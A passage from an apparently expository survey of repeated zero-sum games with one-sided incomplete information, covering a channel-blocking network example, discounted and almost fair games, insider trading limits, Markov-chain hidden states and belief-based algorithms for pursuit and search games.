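Li and Shamma test the programs on a network with two channels between a source and a destination. One channel has capacity 3 and the other capacity 1, and each is equally likely to be the fast one. The administrator knows which it is and picks a channel each round to maximise the traffic that gets through. The attacker can block a channel, at a cost of 1, or just watch for free. The attacker sees which channel the administrator uses but cannot measure the traffic. The administrator's payoff is the traffic plus any blocking cost:

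| | Channel 1 fast: block 1 | Channel 1 fast: block 2 | Channel 1 fast: watch | Channel 2 fast: block 1 | Channel 2 fast: block 2 | Channel 2 fast: watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use channel 1** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Use channel 2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For three rounds, the administrator's program has 35 variables and 65 constraints, and the attacker's has 23 variables and 44 constraints. Both give a total value of 6.57. The strategies are:

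| Channels used so far | Administrator uses 1, if 1 is fast | Administrator uses 1, if 2 is fast | Attacker blocks 1 | Attacker blocks 2 | Attacker watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
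| 2, 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The administrator starts by favouring the fast channel only moderately. If the first two rounds use different channels, Bayes' rule brings the attacker's belief back to about 1/2, and the administrator uses the fast channel for certain in the last round. If both rounds use channel 1, the attacker believes with probability 0.84 that channel 1 is the fast one. Blocking channel 1 is then so attractive that an administrator whose fast channel is channel 1 uses it only 40% of the time in the last round. The attacker watches only in the last round, and only after seeing the same channel twice. Li and Shamma explain that the cost of blocking is small compared with what it saves, unless the attacker is nearly sure which channel is fast and risks wasting that cost on the slow one.

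The attacker's column of numbers can be checked by hand. Suppose channel 1 is fast. If the administrator uses it in all three rounds, the expected payoffs are 2.50, 2.38 and 1.68, or 6.56 in total. The sequence 1, 2, 1 gives 2.50, 1.54 and 2.53, or 6.57. Apart from rounding, every sequence the administrator uses in this case gives the same total, so the administrator cannot gain by choosing one of them over another.

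Comparing this game with two simpler ones shows what the private knowledge is worth. If both sides know which channel is fast, the administrator does best to use it one time in three. This gives 5/3 per round whether the other side blocks that channel or watches, so three rounds are worth 5. If neither side knows, the administrator tosses a coin and gets 2 per round against any action, so three rounds are worth 6. Private knowledge therefore adds 0.57 to the 6 that the administrator could get without it.

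Most of that gain comes from the last round. A single round with private knowledge is worth 2.5, which the administrator gets by using the fast channel. If the administrator does this in the first round, the opponent learns which channel is fast, and the total is only 2.5 + 5/3 + 5/3 = 5.83, less than an administrator without the knowledge would get. Choosing a channel by coin toss for two rounds and using the fast one in the third gives 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.5. The gradual disclosure in the table adds the remaining 0.07.

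Li and Shamma then played the two strategies against each other 5,000 times, and the administrator's total averaged 6.58. This confirms the expected payoff but does not test either strategy against other opponents. The agreement between the two programs is the evidence that the strategies work against any opponent. One program shows that the administrator can get at least 6.57, and the other shows that the attacker can prevent more.

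### Discounted games

In a discounted game, where round t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), the value satisfies the same kind of recursion:

V_λ(p) = max over x of [ λ min over j of Σ_k p_k Σ_i x_k(i) G_k(i, j) + (1 − λ) Σ_i x̄(i) V_λ(p^i) ].

V_λ appears on both sides of the equation, so there is no last round to start from. Li and Shamma therefore use the truncated value, the value of the game cut off after N rounds.

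A strategy needs more care. In each round player 1 solves the truncated game with N + 1 rounds at the current belief, plays only the first move, updates the belief, and starts again. The end of the truncated game therefore always stays N rounds away, and player 1 never reaches the point where the truncated solution reveals everything. Player 1 also has to remember only the belief. Li and Shamma prove that this strategy's guarantee falls short of the value by at most

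2(1 − λ)^(N+1)/λ

times the largest value over all priors. The bound is larger than the error in the truncated value because player 1 can lose a little in every round. With λ = 0.1 and N = 50, where the truncated value is off by at most 0.5%, the strategy may fall short by up to 9%. Even that is out of reach in practice, because a program for 51 rounds with two rows has over 10¹⁵ row histories.

The method therefore works best when the future counts for little. Li and Shamma solve the channel game with λ = 0.7, where N = 4 gives a bound of 0.7%. At equal priors the truncated value is 2.24. The rounds after the fourth carry 0.8% of the weight and every payoff is between 1 and 4, so the true value is between about 2.25 and 2.27. The average over 100 simulated games was 2.35, and chance easily explains a gap of this size. Li and Shamma had predicted an average between 1.96 and 2.59, a much wider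 range than the one for the true value.

The attacker can use the same method, replacing the belief with the allowance from the dual game. At equal priors, the starting allowance is 2.24 in each state, and the error bound is the same.

### How much a known end is worth

In general, player 1's total payoff over T rounds exceeds T cav u(p) by at most a constant times √T. The excess can be much smaller, depending on how much a small disclosure reduces player 1's later payoffs.

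In Game 2, moving player 2's belief from 1/2 to 1/2 ± δ gains player 1 δ/2 in the current round but lowers the payoff by δ² in every later round, because the non-revealing value p(1 − p) falls by that amount. With n rounds still to come, the best δ is 1/(4n), and the net gain is only 1/(16n). The sum of these gains over a long game grows roughly like the logarithm of T. At four rounds the excess is 2/7, only slightly more than the 1/4 that player 1 gets by not using the private information until the last round.

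Disclosure costs nothing later if the non-revealing value is 0 at every belief. Sandomirskiy (2016), in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, calls such games almost fair, because they would be fair if player 1 forgot the state. His examples include a game that Shmuel Zamir published in 1971:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
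|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

At equal priors, suppose player 1 plays Top with probability 0.55 in state a and 0.45 in state b. The average payoff is 0.05 against either column, and player 2's belief moves to 0.55 or 0.45, also a change of 0.05. In this game player 1 can always make the round's gain equal the size of the change in the belief. Maximising the total payoff then means maximising the sum of these changes over T rounds. The belief must stay between 0 and 1, so player 1 gives many small hints instead of a few large ones.

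Mertens and Zamir (1976), in *The normal distribution and repeated games*, proved that √T v_T(p) approaches φ(p), the height of the standard normal density at its p-quantile, the point with probability p below it. At p = 1/2 the height is 0.40, so 100 rounds are worth about 4 in total, or 0.04 a round, while the general bound allows a total of 30. At p = 0.9 the height is 0.18 and the total is about 1.8. De Meyer, in *Repeated Games and the Central Limit Theorem*, connects the normal distribution in such games with the theorem that sums of many small independent quantities are nearly normal. Mertens and Zamir (1995), in *Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution*, found a similar term for games with two states and two-by-two matrices in general, though it must be zero in games like Game 2.

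The square-root rate is also the worst case when there are many states. According to *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (2012), with d states the average exceeds the long-run value by at most M√(2 ln d)/√T, where M is the largest absolute payoff. For any number of states up to 2^T, some game comes within a constant factor of this bound. The bound grows slowly with the number of states. For 101 states it is about 2.6 times the bound for two, so matching the two-state bound takes about seven times as many rounds.

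### An insider on a stock market

*On the strategic origin of Brownian motion in finance* (De Meyer and Saley, 2003) studies an almost fair trading game. An asset will turn out to be worth 1 or 0, and only player 1, the insider, knows which. In each round both players name a price at the same time, and whoever names the higher price buys one unit from the other at that price. If neither player had private information, the game would be symmetric and have value 0.

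Let S be the sum of T independent random numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1. De Meyer (2010), in *Price dynamics on a stock market with asymmetric information*, gives the value of the T-round game as the largest possible average of the asset's worth times S, over all ways of correlating the two. If the asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the maximum is reached by making it worth 1 exactly when S is positive. The value is then 1/4 for one round, 1/3 for two, and about 2.3 for 100. For large T the value is close to φ(p)√(T/3), which again involves the normal density.

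De Meyer defines the price after each round as the asset's expected worth given the moves so far. An insider who always bid high on a good asset would push this price to the asset's full value at once and make no further profit. The optimal insider adds noise to the bids, which makes the price fluctuate. As the number of rounds grows, the price path approaches one driven by a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes are normally distributed and independent of the past. If the asset is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, the price at any time is the probability that the Brownian motion, given its path so far, will end above 0. If the Brownian motion is at 0.5 halfway through, the price is 0.76.

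De Meyer shows that the same limit appears under many trading rules. The rules have to meet five conditions:

- The game has a value for every distribution of the asset's worth.
- A small change in that distribution changes the one-round value only a little.
- Changing the currency unit rescales the value and nothing else.
- Adding a fixed sum of cash to the asset leaves the value unchanged.
- Private information is worth something in at least one case.

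The limiting price at each moment is always an increasing function of the Brownian motion, and the distribution of the asset's final value determines that function. The standard Bachelier and Black–Scholes price models belong to this family. *Price dynamics on a risk averse market with asymmetric information* extends the result to risk-averse traders, once the probabilities are adjusted.

The last condition raises a problem, since an uninformed trader who loses on average would rather not trade. De Meyer answers that some traders have no choice. Market makers, for example, must post prices at which they will buy and sell, and regulators limit the gap between the two.

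The Brownian limit also depends on prices being able to change by arbitrarily small amounts, but real markets have a smallest price step. De Meyer notes that a price grid violates the conditions on currency units and added cash, so his theorem does not apply. Sandomirskiy reports that on such a grid the insider's total profit stays bounded however many rounds there are. The insider must move the price by at least one step to profit, so each profitable bid reveals substantial information. The price then moves randomly up or down the grid until it reaches the true worth, when the insider's advantage ends. The Brownian result is therefore probably a better guide to a market with very fine steps and a moderate number of rounds than to one that trades indefinitely.

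A small almost fair game shows the same effect:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When states a and b are equally likely, player 1 plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b. This yields 1/2 on average in the first round but reveals the state, so every later round is worth 0. The total is 1/2 for any number of rounds, and player 1 cannot increase it by hiding the state for longer.

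Sandomirskiy proves a test that separates the two kinds of almost fair game without solving any of the repeated rounds. The test is based on how player 2's optimal mixture changes with the belief when neither player knows the state. If a finite number of mixtures is enough to cover all beliefs, the total stays bounded by that number times the largest difference between two states' payoffs in the same cell. In the small game two mixtures are enough, because player 2 plays Left when state a has probability below 1/2 and Right when it has probability above 1/2. The bound is therefore 2 × 2 = 4, well above the true 1/2. If the optimal mixture is instead unique and changes with every change in the belief over some range, the total grows like √T. This happens in Zamir's game, where player 2 must play Left with probability (2 − p)/4, where p is the probability of state a.

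## Hidden states that change over time

In the games so far, nature draws the state once. But a rival's costs or a submarine's position can change during the game. The usual model is a Markov chain, in which the state changes at random after each round with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Both players know these probabilities and neither can influence them, but only player 1 sees each new state.

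### Why one disclosure is no longer enough

Take Game 2, which pays 1 at Top-Left in state a and at Bottom-Right in state b. Suppose the state persists from one round to the next with probability r and switches with probability 1 − r. If player 2 ends a round believing that the state is a with probability p, the belief at the start of the next round is

rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2r − 1)(p − 1/2).

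In every round in which player 1 reveals nothing, the distance between player 2's belief and 1/2 is multiplied by 2r − 1. At r = 3/4 it halves each round, so a player 2 who is certain of the state now will be 75% sure next round, 62.5% sure after two rounds and about 56% sure after three.

With a fixed state, player 1 held one lottery at the start because player 2 never forgot the result. Here the state changes, so what player 2 learned becomes less accurate and player 1 can profit by revealing again. At r = 3/4, player 1 gets 1/4 a round by always ignoring the state. Always playing the matching row (Top in state a, Bottom in state b) also gives 1/4, because player 2 then starts each round 75% sure of the state. Player 1 does better by ignoring the state for two rounds, playing the matching row in the third, and repeating. This guarantees 3/16, 15/64 and 7/16 in the three rounds, an average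 of 0.286.

At r = 1/2 each state is a fresh coin toss, so player 2 learns nothing about tomorrow's state from today's row. Player 1 plays the right row every time and gets 1/2, and player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more by tossing a coin. At r = 1 the state never changes, and with a prior of 1/2 the value is 1/4. *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2005) shows that r and 1 − r give the same value, because swapping the names of the states and actions in every second round turns one game into the other. Values of r below 1/2 therefore need no separate treatment.

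### Renault's theorem

Renault, in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information*, proved in 2006 that every such game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. He had to separate using information from revealing it, which coincide when the state is fixed. At r = 1/2, for example, player 1 uses the state in every round and reveals nothing that matters later.

Renault therefore calls a strategy non-revealing if it never changes player 2's belief about the long-run behaviour of the state. In one of his examples, the state either moves back and forth between a and b or stays at c for ever. Under a non-revealing strategy, player 1 may show player 2 whether the state is currently a or b, because that information becomes outdated. Showing whether the state is c counts as revealing, because that never changes.

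When the hidden state changes over time, the non-revealing value u(p) is replaced by w(p), the long-run value when player 1 may use only non-revealing strategies. The value of the game is cav w, evaluated at the long-run state probabilities that the prior leads to. If the state is fixed, w equals u and the formula is Aumann and Maschler's.

The new quantity, w(p), is hard to compute. Solving one matrix game gives u(p), but w(p) is the value of an infinitely long game, and Renault obtains it only as a limit of values of longer and longer games. In Game 2 with r strictly between 0 and 1, the formula does not help, because the chain's starting state has no effect in the long run. Every strategy is therefore non-revealing, and w is the unknown value itself.

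For chains of this kind, Renault gives a short proof that the value exists. Player 2 plays in blocks of N rounds, as with a fixed state. Player 1 plays optimally for N rounds, then ignores the state for a few rounds until player 2's belief has drifted back to the chain's long-run probabilities. This pause barely changes the average payoff when N is large, so both players can guarantee nearly the same amount. The game's value is the smallest average-payoff value of the N-round game, over all N, when play starts from those long-run probabilities. It does not depend on the prior.

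The recursion for a fixed number of rounds still works, except that each new belief must be adjusted for the chance that the state changes before the next round. In Game 2 with r = 2/3 and two rounds, player 1 does best to play the right row for the current state both times, which guarantees 1/2 in the first round and 1/3 in the second. Player 2 can therefore repeat an optimal two-round strategy and lose at most (1/2 + 1/3)/2 ≈ 0.417 a round on average.

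Renault shows that the value stays the same even if player 1 sees the entire sequence of states in advance. He found an optimal strategy for player 2 but left open whether player 1 has one. Neyman later proved that both players have optimal strategies, according to Bressaud and Quas (2014) in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*.

### The effect of patience

Renault's proof gives no useful bound on how fast the value of a finite game approaches its limit. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) gives such a bound for discounted games, where a smaller discount rate λ means more patience.

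If the prior equals the chain's long-run probabilities, the value never rises as the players become more patient. In Game 2 with r = 2/3 and a prior of 1/2, it falls from 0.5, when only the first round counts, to a limit of 0.4. With other priors the value can rise. For example, if player 2 knows the initial state, it rises from 0 to the same limit.

The proof uses a version of the game in which player 2's memory is erased at random times. Each erasure returns player 2's belief to the long-run probabilities, which restarts the game. The random time between erasures has the same effect as discounting, and more frequent erasures correspond to less patience. Since more frequent erasures never hurt player 1, less patience doesn't either.

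An earlier result by Lehrer and Shaiderman shows that if player 2 learns the initial state, the value averaged over the initial states never falls as patience grows. The limit lies between this average and the value when player 2 does not learn the initial state, so the gap between them bounds the error. For a chain that can reach every state and has no fixed cycle, Shaiderman shows that the error is at most a constant times λ log(1/λ). The known bound for a fixed state is a constant times √λ. Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides the bound for a changing state by 50 and the bound for a fixed state by 10. Neither bound is known to be the best possible.

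### Game 2 with r up to 2/3

Hörner and colleagues found the exact value for r between 1/2 and 2/3:

value = r/(4r − 1).

This gives 0.5 at r = 1/2, 0.429 at 0.6 and 0.4 at 2/3.

Player 1's optimal strategy maximizes the payoff it can guarantee in the current round. Let q be the probability that player 2 assigns to the more likely state at the start of the round. If the less likely state is true, player 1 always plays the right row for that state. If the more likely state is true, player 1 plays the right row for that state with probability (1 − q)/q and the other row otherwise. This guarantees an expected payoff of 1 − q, the most player 1 can guarantee in one round, and leaves player 2 indifferent between the columns. Bressaud and Quas call the strategy greedy because it doesn't take into account how revealing information now can reduce player 1's later payoffs.

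At r = 2/3 the belief q takes only two values:

- When q = 2/3, player 1 secures 1/3. With probability 1/3 the row gives away that the more likely state is true, and q is 2/3 again next round. With probability 2/3 player 1 plays the other row, and q becomes 1/2.
- When q = 1/2, player 1 plays the right row and secures 1/2. Next round q is 2/3.

In the long run q is 2/3 in three rounds out of five, so player 1's average payoff is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4.

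Player 2 needs to remember only the last row. After Top, player 2 plays Right with probability 2r/(4r − 1), and after Bottom, Left with the same probability. At r = 2/3 this probability is 0.8. Call a round matched if the current state is the one in which the previous row would be right, that is, a after Top or b after Bottom. Player 1's options are then:

| Round | Player 1 plays | Expected payoff | Probability that the next round is unmatched |
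|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | right row | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Matched | wrong row | 0 | 2/3 |
| Unmatched | right row | 0.8 | 1/3 |
| Unmatched | wrong row | 0 | 2/3 |

Player 1 wants unmatched rounds, so we assign each one a bonus of 0.6. We then adjust each round's payoff by adding the expected bonus of the next round and subtracting the current round's bonus, if it has one. The adjusted payoffs for the four rows of the table are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. The total payoff over T rounds is therefore at most 0.4T + 0.6, however player 1 plays.

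Applying the fixed-state formula to this game would give 0.25, and treating every round as a separate game would give 0.5.

### Game 2 with r above 2/3

Player 2's strategy keeps the loss to r/(4r − 1) for every r of at least 1/2, but when r is above 2/3, player 1 can no longer get that much from the greedy rule. At these values of r, after player 1 plays the row for the state that player 2 thinks less likely, player 2 may still think that state less likely, so the last row alone is no longer enough to tell which state player 2 thinks more likely.

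The greedy rule's payoff has a formula for every r. In each round the guarantee 1 − q equals the probability that player 1 plays the more likely state's row, which resets q to r. The average payoff is therefore one divided by the average time between resets:

greedy payoff = 1/(1 + q₀ + q₀q₁ + q₀q₁q₂ + …),

where q₀ = r and qₙ₊₁ is the larger of f and 1 − f, with f = 3r − 1 − (2r − 1)/qₙ.

Bressaud and Quas proved that the greedy rule remains optimal up to r = 0.719. They built a strategy for player 2 that depends on all the rows since the last reset, and showed that player 1 cannot get more against it than the greedy rule guarantees. In a check at the single point r = 0.7321, the greedy rule was also optimal. At about 0.7328 it is no longer optimal, though the better strategy they found there gains only about 5 × 10⁻²² more per round.

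Bressaud and Quas also settled a question that Hörner and colleagues had raised about r = 3/4 by proving that the greedy rule is not optimal there. The greedy rule earns 0.35267910. They changed it only when q is about 0.52, making player 1 a little less likely to play the right row. This lowers that round's payoff by 1% but reveals less, and the average rises to 0.35267964.

Hörner and colleagues showed that the greedy rule is also optimal at one isolated point beyond the threshold, r ≈ 0.7589, a root of 9r³ − 13r² + 6r − 1 = 0. The value there is exactly r/(1 − 3r + 6r²) ≈ 0.3483. Player 2's belief takes only four values in this case, so a strategy with four memory states is enough.

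The value never rises as r grows from 1/2 to 1, which narrows its possible range for other r. To see why, consider that a less persistent chain behaves like a more persistent one in which a coin toss occasionally redraws the state. Suppose player 2 hears about every redraw, which can only help player 2. Player 1 then faces a series of games with the more persistent chain, each starting from 1/2 and lasting a random time. By Shaiderman's monotonicity result, player 1 gets at least the long-run value of the more persistent game in each of them. The value at r = 3/4 is therefore at most the value at 0.7321, which is 0.362.

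| r | Always ignore the state | Always play the right row | Greedy rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.353 | 0.353 to 0.362 |
| 0.7589 | 0.25 | 0.241 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.25 to 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

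At r = 0.9 the greedy rule does slightly worse than ignoring the state. A solver can approximate the value at any r by running the recursion on a fine grid of beliefs, but the exact value and an optimal strategy are unknown for most r between about 0.732 and 1. Bressaud and Quas conjecture that the greedy rule is not optimal for almost all of these values.

Recent work has not closed this range. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) studies a related problem with no opponent, in which a searcher guesses a moving target's location every day and learns only whether the guess was right. Extra days of searching never reduce the chance of a correct final guess if the target starts from its long-run probabilities, but they can reduce it from other starting points, because the target keeps moving while the searcher learns.

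Pęski and Toikka (2017), in *Value of Persistent Information*, give the exact condition under which one chain is at least as good as another for the informed player in every game. Many pairs of chains cannot be ranked this way, because which chain is better depends on the payoffs.

### An algorithm for two states and short rounds

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives an algorithm for games with two states, a and b, and any payoffs. The players discount the future at rate d per unit of time, and the state leaves a at rate s_a and leaves b at rate s_b. The algorithm computes the limit of the value as the rounds shorten and the probability of a switch in any one round goes to zero.

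Let p be the belief in state a. If player 1 reveals nothing, p slides towards its long-run level p* = s_b/(s_a + s_b). The number μ = d/(s_a + s_b) measures impatience relative to the speed of switching. The algorithm works outwards from p*:

1. Compute u, and find the nearest beliefs on either side of p* where cav u equals u. Between them player 1 keeps the belief at one end until it jumps to the other, and a formula gives the value v. At p* itself, v is cav u(p*).
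2. Move upwards from the edge of the solved interval. If player 1 hides the state, v follows the curve v′(p) = μ(u(p) − v(p))/(p − p*).
3. Player 1 could instead hold the belief at some higher point p′ until it jumps down to p. Then v is a straight line between the two points, with slope μ(u(p′) − v(p))/(p′ − p* + μ(p′ − p)). Find the p′ that gives the steepest line.
4. If that line is steeper than the hiding curve, follow it up to p′. Otherwise follow the curve until a line becomes steeper.
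5. Repeat until p = 1, then do the same downwards to p = 0. The number of steps is always finite.

The optimal strategy may begin by splitting the belief once. Player 1 then either hides the state while the belief moves towards p*, or keeps the belief constant until it jumps at a random time.

One of their examples has these payoffs:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
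|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The state leaves a at rate 1 and never leaves b, and d = 1, so p* = 0 and μ = 1. The function u rises from −2/3 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/3, stays at 0 until p = 2/3, and then rises to 2/3 at p = 1. The algorithm gives the straight line v = p − 2/3 up to p = 1/3, the hiding curve v = −1/(9p) from there to about p = 0.434, and another straight line up to p = 1.

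Suppose the game starts in state a and both players know it. Player 1 signals at once when the state changes to b, but also gives false alarms at 0.77 times the rate of real changes. Until an alarm comes, player 2 stays certain that the state is a. After an alarm, player 2 assigns probability 0.77/1.77 = 0.434 to a. Player 1 then hides the state until this probability falls to 1/3, and holds it there until player 1 reveals, at a random moment, that the state is b. This strategy is worth 0.077, while hiding the state throughout or announcing every change immediately is worth 0.

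For Game 2 with equal switching rates, u is concave and p* = 1/2, so player 1 never reveals anything and the value from a prior of 1/2 is 1/4. By Shaiderman's monotonicity result, the long-run value of Game 2 therefore also falls to 1/4 as r approaches 1. The algorithm does not give the value at r = 3/4, because the state then lasts only four rounds on average and the rounds are far from short.

### When player 1 controls the state

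Renault later extended the existence theorem to games in which the informed player also influences the state. If player 1 is fully informed and player 2 cannot influence how the state changes, the game always has a uniform value. Games with an uncontrolled Markov chain are a special case.

Controlling the state can help player 1 a lot. If player 1 could secretly reset the state in Game 2 after every round, player 1 would choose it with a coin toss and play the right row each time. The value would be 1/2, the same as when r = 1/2, because player 2 can always hold the payoff to 1/2 by tossing a coin.

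*A distance for probability spaces, and long-term values in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) extends the theorem to every sufficiently smooth way of weighting the rounds, including long averages and patient discounting. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that a uniform value also exists when player 1 controls how information about the state evolves and is more informed than player 2 only in their looser sense. Their proof replaces the game with one whose position is player 2's belief about player 1's belief.

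## Pursuit, patrol and network games: computing on beliefs

In pursuit and patrol games, the players' own moves change the state without the other side seeing it, as when a fugitive changes hiding places unseen by the police. Renault's theorem for an informed player who controls the state shows that many such games have a value. But it does not cover games in which the uninformed player's moves also affect the state, and it gives no practical method of computation. Most of the methods come from work on security, where a defender plans against an attacker who may know more. In the rest of this section, the uninformed player maximises and the informed player minimises.

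*Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) studies the general model. At the start of each round the informed player sees the state, then both players choose actions at the same time. The state and actions determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state and of the observation the uninformed player receives. The uninformed player knows only these observations and their own past actions, while the informed player sees everything except the action the opponent is about to take. The payoff in round t is multiplied by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ is below 1, so values are discounted totals, not averages.

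A defender can reasonably plan for an attacker who sees everything, though few real attackers do. The defender often cannot tell what an attacker knows, and a strategy that guarantees a payoff against a fully informed opponent guarantees at least as much against a less informed one.

### A two-cell search game

An evader hides in cell 1 or cell 2. Each round, the searcher opens one cell. If the evader is there, the searcher wins 1 and the game ends. If not, the evader stays or moves unseen to the other cell, and then escapes for good with probability 1/2. The escape has the same effect as a discount factor of 1/2, so the value is the probability that the searcher ever catches the evader.

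Let b be the searcher's probability that the evader is in cell 1. Suppose the searcher opens cell 1 and finds it empty. The evader was then in cell 2, and the new b is the probability with which the evader moves from cell 2 to cell 1. The evader chose that probability and so knows the new belief. In general, after the searcher plays a and observes o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

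Σ_s Σ_e b(s) y_s(e) T(o, s′ | s, a, e),

where y_s(e) is the probability that the evader plays e in state s, and T gives the probability of the observation and the next state. The evader knows every term. If the searcher also had private information, the evader would have to form beliefs about the searcher's belief, the searcher would have to form beliefs about those, and so on. With nested information the chain stops at the first link, and the belief can serve as the position in a game that a solver works out backwards.

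With one round left, the searcher opens the likelier cell and wins with probability m, the larger of b and 1 − b. This is smallest at b = 1/2, so in the round before, an evader who has not been found tosses a coin to choose the next cell. With one more round to play, the value is therefore

V_{n+1}(b) = m + (1 − m) × 1/2 × V_n(1/2).

At b = 1/2 the values for one to four rounds are 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664. They approach 2/3, and the value of the endless game is V(b) = m + (1 − m)/3.

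### Kartik and Nayyar's construction

Kartik and Nayyar prove that this kind of backward calculation is valid when the game has a fixed number of rounds. They divide what the players know into common information, which both have, and private information. They replace each player with a coordinator who sees only the common information and chooses a prescription, a rule that assigns a mixed action to everything the player might privately know. In the two-cell game the evader's prescription might be "from cell 1, move with probability 0.3; from cell 2, move with probability 0.6". The searcher has no private information, so the searcher's prescription is just a probability of searching each cell.

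The two coordinators have the same information, but neither can compute the belief without knowing which prescriptions the other has used. Kartik and Nayyar therefore define an expanded game in which both coordinators also see all past prescriptions. The lower value of a game is what the maximiser can guarantee, and the upper value is the lowest ceiling the minimiser can impose. They prove that the lower and upper values of the expanded game always lie between those of the original. When one player knows everything and both remember what they have seen, the original game has a value, so all four numbers are equal. The value then follows from

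V_t(b) = min over prescriptions y of max over mixtures x of [expected payoff in round t + expected V_{t+1}(new belief)],

starting from zero after the last round.

Two results make this recursion manageable. The informed player needs to consider only the current state, not earlier ones. The uninformed player's mixture does not affect the belief update, because the update uses the action itself, which both players see.

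The recursion gives the informed player an optimal strategy for the original game, which is to play the minimising prescription at the current belief and update the belief with it. For the uninformed player it gives a strategy only for the expanded game. In the original game the evader can exploit that strategy, as is usually the case with replies based on beliefs. At b = 1/2 both cells are equally good, so the searcher may open cell 1 every time and never find an evader who settles in cell 2. In the expanded game the searcher would see the new prescription and switch to cell 2, but in the original game it needs a different kind of memory, such as the regret vector of Li and colleagues.

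For larger games, Kartik and Nayyar propose an approximation. At each stage, the solver samples beliefs, computes the value at each one with a convex program, and fits a maximum of linear functions to these values by least squares. The fitted function can lie above or below the true value, and they do not establish how many samples a given accuracy requires.

The same idea works for attacks on networks. Zheng and Castanon (2013), in *Decomposition techniques for Markov zero-sum games with nested information*, study network interdiction, in which an attacker tries to disrupt a network and a defender protects it. The defender knows the state of the network, but the attacker may not learn whether earlier attacks succeeded. Zheng and Castanon split the game into much smaller one-stage games, linked by a single value function at each stage that depends on an information state summarizing the past.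 Working backwards through the stages gives the value, and a second step finds strategies for both players that achieve it.

### Bounds instead of exact values

In an endless discounted game, a solver can apply the recursion repeatedly to any initial guess. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the value, but they can be difficult to store. In problems with a single decision-maker, the exact method can turn N linear functions into A × N^O, where A is the number of actions and O the number of observations. With two of each, one function can become 2, then 8, 128, 32,768 and about 2.1 billion.

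*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) introduced the first algorithm for discounted pursuit games with no time limit and a fully informed evader. Its value functions depend on the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader, but not on the history of moves. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) then adapted a method for single decision-makers that works on one belief at a time. A 2020 paper gives the full proofs and larger experiments.

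The method relies on the value being convex in the belief. The argument is the same as for concavity in the one-round games, except that the uninformed player, here the searcher, now maximises. Any strategy of the searcher guarantees some expected payoff α(s) in each state s, and so guarantees Σ_s b(s) α(s) at belief b. The value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex.

The algorithm stores a lower and an upper bound on the value in different forms.

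- The lower bound is a list of vectors α, each a guarantee in every state. At belief b it is the largest Σ_s b(s) α(s) on the list. The first vector comes from a searcher who chooses all actions with equal probability.
- The upper bound is a list of beliefs with a number at each one that the value cannot exceed. Because the value is convex, it lies on or below any straight line drawn between two of these points. The first points come from the game in which the searcher also sees the state, which a solver can handle by ordinary methods.

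Adding vectors can only raise the lower bound, and adding points can only lower the upper bound. Horák and colleagues also limit the slope of the upper bound, because the value changes by at most δ = (U − L)/2 per unit of distance between beliefs. Here U and L are the largest and smallest possible total payoffs, and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities.

### The linear program at one belief

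To improve the lower bound at belief b, the algorithm solves a one-round game in which the stored vectors stand in for the future. The searcher chooses the probability x(a) of each action, and for every action and observation a weighted average of the stored vectors as the plan to follow next:

maximise Σ_s b(s) w(s), subject to

w(s) ≤ Σ_a x(a) R(s, a, e) + γ Σ_{a,o,s′} T(o, s′ | s, a, e) β_{a,o}(s′) for every state s and evader's action e,

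β_{a,o}(s′) = Σ_i μ_{a,o}(i) α_i(s′) for every a, o and s′,

Σ_i μ_{a,o}(i) = x(a) for every a and o, and Σ_a x(a) = 1, with no x or μ negative.

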